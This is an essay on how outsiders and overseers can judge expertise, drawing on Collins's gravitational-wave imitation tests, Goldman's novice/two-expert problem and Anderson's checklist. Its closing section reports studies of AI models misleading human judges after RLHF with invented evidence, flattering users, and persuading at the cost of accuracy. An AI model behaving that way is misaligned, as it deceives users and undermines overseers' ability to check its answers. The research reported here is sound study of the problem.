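By 2015 Collins suspected that his knowledge had faded, and he arranged a larger test that also produced some evidence on the reviewer's point. The physicist who had helped with the first test wrote eight new questions. One asked how making a detector's laser ten times as powerful would change its sensitivity at different frequencies. A good answer needs no calculation but must include two effects. More light reduces the noise from counting photons, which limits the detector at high frequencies, but it also shakes the mirrors more, which reduces sensitivity at low frequencies.

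Nine people each answered eight questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work and this kind of test, and Collins himself. Collins shuffled the 72 answers individually so that markers could not follow one person from question to question. The markers gave each answer between one point ("does not know GW physics") and four ("knows GW physics"), so each person's total could range from 8 to 32.

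Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, along with two informed social scientists, two social scientists without that background, and Collins. He later added a particle physicist and an optics theorist from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern. The table gives each group's average mark and, at the bottom, the difference between the first and third rows.

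| Who answered | Marked by 4 specialists | Marked by Collins | Marked by 2 informed social scientists | Marked by 2 outside physicists | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave specialists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 13 | 23 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 11 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
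| *Specialists minus informed social scientists* | *10* | *12* | *7* | *4* | *0* |

The specialists gave Collins 25, two points below their colleagues and well above everyone else. The astronomers and astrophysicists got 19, hardly more than the social scientists, although they knew something about the subject. The best of them told Collins that he had drawn on seminars by gravitational-wave physicists, popular articles, and papers he had read for review and policy committees. Many people who sit on such committees must have this kind of knowledge, but the answers based on it averaged only slightly above "unconvincing".

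The columns show how well people could judge answers, which is closer to what an overseer has to do. The social scientists with no background gave everyone between 17 and 20. Collins concludes that the public "are very easy to fool". Two people are weak evidence for that, though their marks do suggest that all confident technical answers looked alike to them. The informed pair did much better, putting the specialists seven points above the informed social scientists, but they were also generous to the astronomers and astrophysicists. Collins does not say whether the informed pair were the same two people who had answered the questions.

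The two outside physicists disagreed, which their average doesn't show. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19. So training in physics was enough for one of them to recognise the specialists but didn't visibly help the other. The first was also the only marker to put Collins clearly below the specialists. Collins finds this puzzling and thinks it might be due to style. Neither result proves the Physics World reviewer wrong, because a referee with a whole paper can check the mathematics and the data, and these markers had only short answers in words.

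Collins marked the specialists 12 points higher than the informed social scientists, a wider gap than the specialists gave. This does not show that he was the better judge, because he was one person, he marked more severely than the specialists, and he had answered the same questions himself, so he could compare each answer with what he already believed. Still, it is impressive that someone who could not do the physics marked the specialists more than twice as high as the informed social scientists without knowing who had written what.

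### Where Collins marked the physicists down

Collins was less reliable when he compared himself with the specialists. They had scored him two points below their colleagues, but he scored himself five points above them. This was partly because people generally think their own answers are right. He marked the papers four months after writing his answers and recognised only two of them, but he would still have agreed with the rest. He estimates that he gave himself two or three points too many.

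The rest came from Collins's marks for the physicists. When he rechecked them, he found that he had marked one answer carelessly and misunderstood two because he was out of date. He reckons that with his old level of contact he would have given the physicists 25, and one more point if he had been careful. One of the two misunderstandings was about how a detector's performance at low frequencies helps physicists work out the masses and position of a merging pair of stars.

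The other was his mistake about wind and underground detectors. A technical review from 2000 had attributed the disturbance, which physicists call gravity gradients, to tides and weather, much as Collins did. By 2011 another review had named seismic waves as the main source. A detector has to be much deeper to escape those waves than to escape the wind, and few physicists were thinking of going that deep because they had other ways of compensating. Collins had followed the subject closely enough to hold a definite, well-informed view, and that view led him to reject the right answers, which a complete beginner would have had no reason to mark down.

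His overall mark of 25 did not show this. Someone can do well across eight questions and still be wrong on the one where they are most confident, and a judge who has to approve or reject a single proposal can't average over eight answers.

### What the questions leave out

Specialists could set the questions in both tests because the field had largely settled how to answer them, so a person could do well by having absorbed what physicists already agreed on. Neither test required anyone to do what Collins had done in his argument with Barish, where he worked out an objection that Barish had not raised. To find out whether fluent outsiders can judge something new, an experimenter could show them proposals written before the results were known, and compare their verdicts with those of specialists and with what happened.

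Also, no one was trying to mislead the markers about physics. A pretender in an Imitation Game lies about who they are but tries to answer as accurately as possible, because a false answer is likely to give them away. An adviser who wanted a bad proposal accepted would use the same fluency to make a false claim sound right. The marks don't show how Collins or the specialists would have coped with such an adviser. Language models can now talk fluently about technical subjects, so sounding like an insider is a weaker sign of understanding than it was in 2006.

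Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, treats passing an Imitation Game as a practical definition of understanding, which lets him avoid arguing about what goes on in a person's mind. He says the experiments support his view of language and practice but don't prove it. The definition is convenient for comparing groups, but passing doesn't establish that a person will judge a new proposal well, which would need a separate test.

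Few people who claim interactional expertise will ever take a formal test. Collins and Evans suggest that such people ask themselves whether they could pass one in principle, with the questions limited to technical substance, and if not, which questions they would fail. This is a sensible way to find gaps that a person already suspects, but it can miss others. In 2015, for example, Collins would not have listed the question about underground detectors.

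## Knowing whom to believe inside a field

In the 2015 test, Collins shuffled the answers so that markers would not know who had written them. Scientists seldom judge each other's claims this way. They usually know who is making a claim, whether that person is careful, and whether anyone else takes the work seriously. Collins and Evans call the ability to judge experts meta-expertise and distinguish several kinds.

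### Judging from outside and from inside

Some ways of judging experts need no technical knowledge. Ubiquitous discrimination is the ability to tell trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones, which people learn by growing up in a society. They use it to choose between politicians and to trust a bank rather than a stranger with their savings. Local discrimination is the same ability improved by knowing particular people or places. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that years of comparing official statements with what happened had given people living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria good reason to distrust its spokesmen.

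Other kinds require some understanding of the work. A connoisseur has learned how to judge a skill without learning to practise it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* gives the example of an architect who has never laid a tile but can still recommend tiles. Downward discrimination is the ability to judge someone less skilled than oneself, as a driving instructor judges a learner. (Collins and Evans also include the "referred expertise" that managers bring from one field to another.)

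Collins and Evans hold that social judgements can work in any direction, but that technical judgements are reliable only downwards, when the judge is more expert than the person being judged. Someone who can't follow an argument may be unable to tell whether it is too advanced for them or wrong. A weak chess player can easily mistake a grandmaster's sacrifice for a blunder. If Collins and Evans are right, no overseer could reliably judge a superhuman plan on its technical merits, because the overseer would be judging upwards.

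The marks from 2015 provide a rough test of the claim that people can judge expertise "only downwards". The informed social scientists who marked the answers gave the specialists much higher marks than members of their own group, so they could recognize greater knowledge than their group's. This suggests that the claim is too strong, at least when the gap is large and the questions have settled answers. But Collins made the kind of error the claim predicts when he marked the physicists down where they knew something he didn't. An overseer who disagreed with a superhuman plan would have the same difficulty telling whether the mistake was in the plan or in their own judgment.

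### Turning social knowledge into technical verdicts

In *Transmuted Expertise*, Collins and Weinel (2011) argue that outsiders who have no contact with a field's specialists can sometimes judge a technical question using what they know about people and institutions. They call this transmuted expertise because it turns social knowledge into technical judgement.

Collins and Weinel use the Moon landings as an example. Physical scientists asked why they believe in the landings tend to mention details such as how the dust settled, which NASA could have faked. Collins and Weinel think the Soviet Union's silence is much better evidence, since the Soviets had a strong motive to expose a hoax, which a person can recognize without knowing any physics.

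Cold fusion shows how an expert's record can mislead. Martin Fleischmann, who helped found the field, was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an excellent scientific record, and he kept believing in the effect after most scientists had rejected it. By the end of the 1990s, an ordinary newspaper reader could have known that scientists had tried cold fusion and given up on it. The reader needed to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, which is easier than judging Fleischmann's physics.

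President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa got this kind of judgement wrong in 1999. His government was refusing to give pregnant women AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of passing HIV to a child. Mbeki said that a large scientific literature showed the drug was dangerous, and he urged members of parliament to read it on the internet. Weinel later found only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s arguing that the risks outweighed the benefits, against hundreds that acknowledged risks but favoured the drug. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) repeats an estimate that the policy led to 10,000 avoidable deaths.

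These cases are fairly easy because nearly all the specialists were on one side, yet many people got them wrong. Collins and Weinel accept that everyday discrimination is not very reliable. They claim only that a decision based on it can be the best available at the time. *Defending Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also quotes Collins as granting that non-specialists may sometimes know enough to see that something is distorting the normal scientific process.

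Insiders have a better version of this social knowledge. They know which people and papers in their field deserve to be taken seriously, which Collins and Weinel call domain-specific discrimination. Scientists need it because experiments often can't settle a dispute by themselves. If a rival fails to find an effect, the scientist who first reported it can say the rival did the experiment badly. The main sign that someone has done a difficult experiment well is that it gives the right result, but the two scientists disagree about what the right result is. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. Scientists usually get out of it by considering who is skilled and who has a good reputation.

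### Weber's 1996 paper

Joseph Weber began the search for gravitational waves with large metal bars, which he expected to vibrate when a wave passed through. He reported frequent signals, and other physicists built detectors to check. *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection* (2019) describes several experiments reported between 1972 and 1974, none of which found anything like Weber's results. By about 1975, most specialists no longer believed him.

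In 1996 Weber and a co-author published a paper claiming that his earlier signals were correlated with gamma-ray bursts, then unexplained flashes of radiation from space. The paper looked respectable, and the result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right. Collins asked scientists across the field what they thought of it and found that nobody but him had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that they dismissed the paper without checking it for mistakes.

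Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg used the paper to test whether an outsider could recognise its status from the text. Ginsparg founded arXiv, a website where physicists post papers before journals review them. Its software flags unusual submissions for human moderators, and the rest generally go online without further review. One filter compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities. Another measures only the author's use of very common words. A paper may be an outlier because it has the wrong distribution of words such as "and" or "that", according to Nautilus, a science magazine.

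In the year from July 2014, moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions. The filters had flagged 88% of the rejected papers that they were able to process. This figure probably overstates the share of unsuitable papers the filters catch, since moderators are less likely to examine a paper that the software has passed. When Ginsparg ran Weber's paper through the filters, they did not flag it, even though it was nearly 20 years old.

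The filters also passed a 1978 paper on the pressure exerted by sound waves. Reyes-Galindo had once cited it in a paper of his own, with the approval of a senior co-author, a physicist who had published in acoustics. A referee told them that the 1978 paper belonged to a "silly polemic" and recommended other references. Even the co-author had not known the paper's reputation, though the evidence for that reputation is one referee's opinion.

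Citation counts are not much more help, because plenty of sound papers attract few citations and some discredited ones attract many. By August 2015 Google Scholar listed eight citations of Weber's paper, three of them by Collins. Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper, which started the scare over the MMR vaccine, had 2,142.

Collins and colleagues treat the filters as a generous stand-in for an outsider who reads the scientific literature. The filters are a good stand-in for someone who knows how physics papers sound, but a person can also look up the author or learn that gravitational-wave physicists don't consider the journal, *Il Nuovo Cimento*, prestigious. The experiment shows that a paper's wording can conceal its poor reputation, but not that an outsider who made inquiries would fail to discover it.

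### What a legislator could have known

In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that the interferometers that became LIGO would be a waste of money because, according to his new theory, the far less expensive bar detectors were much more sensitive than physicists had thought. Collins reports that the letter posed no problem for mainstream physicists, but he asks how an outside decision-maker was supposed to judge it.

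The 1996 paper did not exist yet, so a legislator could not have used its neglect as evidence. But the failed attempts to repeat Weber's results were on record, and the legislator could have asked why other people's bars had found nothing if bars were so sensitive. Weber could have answered that the others had done their experiments badly, and the legislator would then have been caught in the experimenter's regress.

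The legislator could also have asked other physicists, but some of them had an interest in the answer. Collins and colleagues mention an article written only to discredit another detection claim, made partly by Weber, because its authors thought the claim might damage LIGO's funding. Builders of bar detectors had the opposite interest, since Weber's theory would have made their instruments more valuable. If they had rejected the theory, that would have been significant evidence against it, but an Italian group that worked with bars continued to support Weber.

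Collins concludes that decision-makers in a democracy have to rely on the opinion of mainstream scientific institutions. This was good advice for a legislator in 1992, since it was much easier to find out what most specialists thought than to assess the theory. LIGO's detection of gravitational waves in 2015 supported the mainstream view. The policy will fail when the mainstream is wrong, and an outsider usually can't tell when that is.

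### Losing touch with the people

By 2015, Collins felt the loss of his domain-specific discrimination, the ability to judge whom to believe within a field, more than his technical lapses, which he could repair quickly. He thought it takes years to get to know the abilities and biases of a whole community.

When LIGO recorded its first signal in September 2015, Collins saved 104 emails from the first Monday and Tuesday. They came from 45 people, of whom he knew only about 20. He estimates that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he told one physicist that he found an argument very weird, the physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins didn't know the person, so he couldn't tell how seriously to take the argument.

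This is one person's account of his own decline, and he did not measure how many wrong judgements it caused. It still raises a problem for training overseers. A course could update their technical knowledge fairly quickly, but they would have to keep meeting practitioners to know whose warnings about a plan to take seriously.

### Whether language models have this knowledge

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that language models lack domain-specific discrimination, the ability to judge whom to believe within a field, because scientists acquire it mostly through conversation in small groups. They start from an earlier study in which Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor claimed that interferometers of the usual design could not detect the waves. One physicist said of the author, "This man knows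 how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still chose not to study it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, he had accomplished little, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity.

Collins and Thorne asked 18 language models whether vaccines cause autism, but did not show this paper to any model. All 18 answers were no. Collins and Thorne attribute this to a settled written consensus, perhaps with corrections by developers, and plan to repeat the question to see whether political pressure changes the answers.

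Their other experiment used the Monty Hall problem. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B then wins the car two times out of three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new version of the problem in which survivors play the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching. All ten people who gave usable answers considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case it is better to stay with box A.

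Collins and Thorne conclude that models improve on such puzzles mainly because people write about the puzzles, and that models fail when a question is really new. The comparison was not quite fair. The human respondents had just been told how the original puzzle worked, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. Collins and Thorne also discarded four human replies, one of which was a bare "yes", the same answer the models gave. More importantly, the puzzle tests whether a model notices a change in what people would want, not whether it knows which scientists to believe.

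They followed this with a paper in *AI & Society* in June 2026, written with Evans and Paul Newbury, which lists 13 kinds of problem with language models and gives an example of each. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that people learn from childhood how to judge whether information is reliable and when to admit that they don't know. Models lack this "classroom sensibility", as the paper calls it, and have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even without a reliable basis. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, gives an early example. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and its list of his books included one that apparently didn't exist and two that were by other people and had altered titles. Examples like these show that a failure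 can happen, but not how often it happens or whether later models share it.

A critic could reply that much of what insiders know about each other can be found in writing. Most of the physicists' reasons for ignoring the fringe paper concerned the author's record, the journal or the pattern of citations, and a model with a search tool could look these up. Collins and Thorne accept that models might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but object that relying on what is statistically usual would exclude every radical idea. The physicists ran the same risk, and one of them admitted that he might be missing "an unknown Einstein".

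Collins's later work gives the critic some support. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) put 11 questions to ChatGPT 5.1, several of them based on fringe theories. One was whether the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, could be derived from the best way of packing objects together. The answer was that this had no theoretical basis. Two physicists scored the model's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. The model could therefore separate mainstream from fringe physics where the consensus was well documented. But a version that the team set up to treat fringe papers as authoritative gave fluent fringe answers, and the non-physicists on the team say they could not have spotted the difference without help.

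Models did worse on less familiar questions. The same team asked several models to write up a supposed LIGO discovery of a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun orbiting a much larger black hole. Only one or two responses included the fact that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none included the fact that LIGO could not have detected the pair. The team had asked only for a paper, so some models might have found the errors if asked to check for them.

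Studies of peer review come closer to testing whether models know what insiders value. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found that several models could use titles and abstracts to tell which papers experts had recommended, but struggled to reproduce the experts' finer ratings. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from two 2024 finance meetings. Papers that it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years, after controlling for the authors' reputations. Its judgements of correctness and exposition predicted publication, but its judgements of originality and significance did not. GPT-5 showed the same split between correctness and contribution. This fits Collins's view that knowing what matters to a field is harder to get from text than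 knowing what is correct, though GPT-5 is no longer a recent model.

Nobody seems to have published a re-test of the apocalypse puzzle on current models. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon pass it because their own paper would add the answer to the written record. A re-test could not count against their view, since they would attribute a pass to the published answer and a failure to a lack of understanding. Weber's 1996 paper has the same drawback as a test case, because Collins has made its reputation well known. A better test would compare models' and insiders' judgements of papers that insiders privately ignore and nobody has criticised in print.

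Models may also gain access to more of what insiders tell each other. Collins and Thorne treat emails between people who know one another as a continuation of conversation, and they can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from its talk as Collins did. They think the model, like Collins, would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. But it could read everything each member had written to the group over the years and check whose claims had held up, which Collins had no time to do with his 45 correspondents.

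## What a novice can learn from arguments, credentials and interests

For years, when someone made a strange claim about gravitational waves, Collins almost always knew who they were and where they stood in the field. A patient whose two doctors disagree doesn't know the doctors' colleagues that well and has no time to get to know them. Goldman's novice/two-expert problem is the question of what such a patient can reasonably conclude from the evidence he does have.

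Scientists usually compare a colleague's claims with what they already believe about their field, and then give some weight to the people that colleague respects. A novice can't do this because he has no such beliefs to start from. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, but this rule doesn't help a novice when a urologist and a radiation oncologist contradict each other, because it supports both.

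Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might favour one expert:

- the arguments each gives for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by people who know the field, including formal credentials
- signs of interests or biases
- past track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts, but a juror can't leave the courtroom to look one up. Agreement among other experts adds little if they only repeat each other. So novices often have to rely on how the experts argue, who certified them and what they stand to gain.

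### Winning the argument

A novice has direct argumentative justification for a conclusion if the argument itself gives them good reason to accept the premises and to think that the premises support the conclusion. It then no longer matters who made the argument. Novices can rarely get this kind of justification, because most of the premises are esoteric.

In indirect argumentative justification, a novice treats how well each expert argues as evidence of who knows more. Suppose the radiation oncologist answers every objection the urologist raises, and he never answers hers. The patient can't tell whether her answers are true, but he may still infer that she did better because she knows more, and that the doctor who knows more is probably right. Goldman calls the step from performance to knowledge an inference to the best explanation, and considers it reasonable but not conclusive. He gives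 much less weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert replies.

The patient may be wrong to think that the expert answered each objection. He can observe that she said something in reply, but not whether it answered the objection. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), gives an example from arguments about evolution. A denialist says there are no transitional fossils, and a palaeontologist lists a series of animals leading from a four-legged land mammal to modern whales. If the denialist replies that two of these animals were reptiles, the reply is false but has the form of a rational answer. A layperson could not fault it without knowing some palaeontology.

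Good answers in a debate may come from more practice rather than greater knowledge. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A novice may also underrate an expert who debates poorly. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, mentions the mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. In a debate he might have lost to a much weaker mathematician.

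The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, points out that demeanour is an especially bad guide to expertise where there is a lucrative market for it. Goldman's examples are ancient Greece in the days of the sophists and modern adversarial courts. A lawyer who can choose among several experts has good reason to hire the one who will impress the jury. If both sides do this, the jury will see two impressive witnesses, regardless of which one knows more.

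The last step, inferring that the better-informed doctor is right, can fail too. She may be wrong about this patient, or a bias may affect her judgement on this one question. Both doctors may also be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much these failures matter. Suppose a doctor who knows more than her opponent would answer every objection 80% of the time, and one who knows less would do so 20% of the time. A patient who started with no preference should then be 80% confident that the doctor who answered everything knows more. If the better-informed doctor is right in 70% of such disputes, and exactly one of the two is right, his confidence in her conclusion should be 62%:

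0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Now suppose coaching lets the less knowledgeable doctor answer everything 70% of the time. The same performance should then leave him only 51% confident in her conclusion, barely better than chance.

Arguments are more useful for ruling people out. In Anderson's example, the denialist might repeat that there are no transitional fossils, as if the palaeontologist had never mentioned the whales. Anderson calls this dialogic irrationality, and a layperson can recognise it without knowing anything about fossils. The test works only if the two sides have engaged with each other, and a competent impostor will pass it. But the novice has a fair reason to discount anyone who fails.

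### Who certifies the certifiers

A medical licence shows that other doctors have examined its holder and were satisfied. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners think fundamental. But credentials only lengthen Hardwig's chain of trust, since the patient can't judge the examiners either, or the doctors who accredited them.

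The regress can stop at something the novice can see. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen says that he can barely understand what aeronautical engineers say about aeroplanes but trusts the discipline because planes rarely fall out of the sky. That safety record gives him reason to trust the discipline's licences and peer review. Goldman similarly argues that if novices have seen some experts succeed repeatedly, they can infer that the people those experts taught probably have similar knowledge.

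Not every profession has results like these. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals were highly credentialed but that their expertise was scientifically doubtful. If Dawes was right, credentials in that field showed only that its members approved of each other.

Grundmann proposes a different stopping point. Laypeople can treat scientists as experts in a minimal sense because science, when it works properly, selects its members through training, open competition and criticism. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that a field has stopped working this way, as Soviet genetics did under Lysenko. The proposal is sensible, but much depends on what counts as working properly and whether laypeople can find out when a field does not. Grundmann suggests that journalists may help them find out, but then laypeople also have to know which journalists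 to believe.

Credentials are also better evidence of an expert's past work than of their present reliability. The virologist Peter Duesberg was already famous when he began to deny that a virus causes AIDS. In long-running disputes, both sides usually have good credentials. Levy's examples include Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of industries that disputed scientific findings. The prostate patient has the same difficulty without anyone behaving badly, because both of his doctors are fully qualified. Their certificates are useful for ruling out quacks, but they don't help him choose.

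### Who pays, and what everyone in the field wants

If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the unbiased one. A biased expert may be sincere. Someone who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain kind of lawsuit needs to perform well to keep being hired, and this may influence what they believe.

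Goldman supports this with a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Friedberg and colleagues found that 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The difference does not prove that company money distorted the analyses, since companies may mainly fund analyses of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a reader learns little from a company-funded analysis that does not go against the drug, because 95% of them don't. An unfavourable one would be more informative.

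Financial interest is one of the more practical cues because novices can often find out who is paying an expert. It is less useful when both experts have something to gain. A surgeon earns money from operations and a radiation oncologist from radiotherapy, so the prostate patient can discount both and still not know what to do.

Comparing interests can also take more knowledge than it seems to. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists have a financial motive too, because their salaries depend on grants. The usual reply is that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that overturning it would probably take years and the help of many laboratories, which a dissenter would struggle to get. He thinks climate scientists are less compromised than paid sceptics, but that a novice who is really unsure can't establish this by looking at incentives. Influence can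 also be hard to see in the work itself. The tobacco industry paid for research on real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and a novice who checked the findings would have found nothing false.

The hardest case is a bias that a whole field shares. The novice has no unbiased expert to compare the others with, and each new opinion seems to confirm the first. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. A field that excludes people with certain viewpoints may never collect some of the relevant evidence, or may not see its significance. A field that competes with neighbouring fields for money may exaggerate the strength of its results, especially to outsiders. Rival fields may point this out, but they also have an interest in the dispute because they compete for the same money.

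Because two specialties treat his disease, the prostate patient can see that specialists lean towards their own treatment. If only urologists treated it, he could consult ten of them and mistake their shared preference for a medical fact.

### A checklist for citizens

Anderson combines cues like these into a procedure for the public. She wants to show that democracies can base policy on science that most voters cannot assess, if voters can work out whom to trust. Voters need only a high-school education and the ability to search the web to apply her criteria.

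| What to judge | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Training in the field, recent research in it, and recognition by other researchers |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, past plagiarism or faked data, selective use of evidence, misrepresentation of opponents |
| Epistemic responsibility | Avoiding peer review, refusing to share data, repeating refuted claims, promoting theories that the public knows to be baseless |
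| Consensus | Reviews of the literature, surveys of experts, reports by scientific academies |

She ranks expertise on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree or a professional qualification in a distant field. Next come scientists with doctorates in other fields, and above them those outside scientists whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician checking the statistics. The top four levels are, in ascending order, people with doctorates in the field, those who regularly publish in it, those whose current work other experts build on, and the field's leaders. The weight of testimony rises most steeply over the top three levels.

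Anderson applies the procedure to climate change. She allows the citizen only the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links from them, since more would be too much to ask. Starting from Wikipedia's article on global warming, she finds that a citizen could soon learn that the experts agree and that dissenters have mostly avoided or failed peer review. She concludes that Americans who reject climate science could judge it correctly but are not inclined to. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with one's values.

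Climate change is an easy test in one respect, because nearly all the highly ranked experts are on one side. Anderson advises suspending judgement on questions where the experts have not reached a consensus. A citizen can often do that, but a patient who needs treatment can't, and an overseer who withholds approval of a plan has in effect rejected it.

### Whether it takes an expert to find one

Nguyen calls a field obvious if outsiders can see whether its results are any good, as with car repair, and subtle if they can't. He can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage, for example. An outsider can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for instance, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. A cognitive island is a subtle field without any such link, so only people who already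 have some expertise in it can recognise expertise in others. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

A field's visible successes can justify trusting it without settling which of two qualified members is right. Outsiders can check some of medicine's claims, for example, because anyone can see that antibiotics cure infections. But this gives a prostate patient whose two doctors disagree reason to trust both of them.

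The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that expert advice about morality is useless, because only people who don't need a moral expert could recognise one. Nguyen replies that most people who seek advice are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. He imagines having an academic adviser, Scott, who keeps challenging his considered views with new arguments. After thinking them over, he usually finds them better than his own. He can therefore conclude that Scott is the greater expert, although he could not have thought of the arguments himself. If this is right, people can sometimes recognise expertise greater than their own, which Collins and Evans doubted.

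This ability depends on already having sound judgement. Nguyen warns of runaway echo chambers, in which people with flawed judgement choose advisers who share the flaw, and the advisers make it worse. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. An overseer with a little training would have the same weakness, because a mistake in what they had learned would affect which advisers seemed good to them.

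Levy's objection applies to many more fields. He argues that a novice needs real expertise to use any of Goldman's criteria when a dispute persists. The novice has to see past rhetoric to judge whether an expert has won the argument, and has to know how the research works to judge whether funding is corrupting. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field judges questions in another, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy thinks that novices who choose between experts do much the same thing with even less knowledge.

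He accepts that people use these cues, but thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts the people they employ, while a climate sceptic checks credentials with institutions that other sceptics trust. Research by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) draw on in *Non experts*, fits this view. Mercier found that when others tell them something, people already consider the speaker's past performance, access to information and incentives, so reminding them to do so may not change much.

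Johnny Brennan, another philosopher, is more hopeful but still cautious. He thinks that novices will find Anderson's criteria harder to use than she expects, and that people who already hold wrong opinions need them most and are least likely to apply them correctly. He recommends that novices examine their own reliability as critically as an expert's. Credentials can be hard to interpret even for philosophers who have studied the problem. Brennan classes William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, as a trespasser, and asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy replies that climate science depends heavily on physics, so being a physicist does not show that Happer is trespassing.

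Levy is persuasive about long public disputes in which one side can pay for impressive spokesmen, but simple checks have already failed to settle those disputes. Levy says that if track records could resolve such a dispute, people would already have used them. Simple checks can still help in the many disagreements that are less contrived. A patient who discovers that one of two doctors has no licence, or owns shares in the clinic he recommends, has learned something useful without becoming an expert. Goldman claims no more than this, and calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

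Levy advises changing novices' surroundings so that the signs of expertise are harder to fake, instead of coaching the novices. Growing cities faced a similar problem when buyers no longer knew sellers personally, and they developed regulation and trade associations to guarantee quality. This suggests that an organisation overseeing AI should put at least as much effort into checking its advisers as into teaching staff to judge them.

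### An adviser trained to win approval

Training an AI system on human approval creates the market for demeanour that Brewer warned about, in which experts are rewarded for seeming credible. Human experts usually become fluent in a subject partly by learning it, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge. But approval training rewards whatever convinces the reviewer, so when the reviewer can't check an answer, a convincing wrong answer is rewarded as much as a correct one.

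In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make language models mislead people without anyone intending it. People judged the models' answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with three to ten minutes for each question. Some questions were about long reading passages and others were programming problems. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Judges accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The models were small even for 2024, and judges with more time might have caught more of the errors. Still, the experiment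 shows that a reply can seem to answer an objection without doing so.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering responses as better and trusted the flattering model more, so training on such ratings would make the problem worse.

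In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate persuasion by 19 models, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A listener who took many relevant facts as a sign of expertise would therefore have given more credit to less accurate advisers. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar worry about safety research, but they support it with an argument rather than an experiment.

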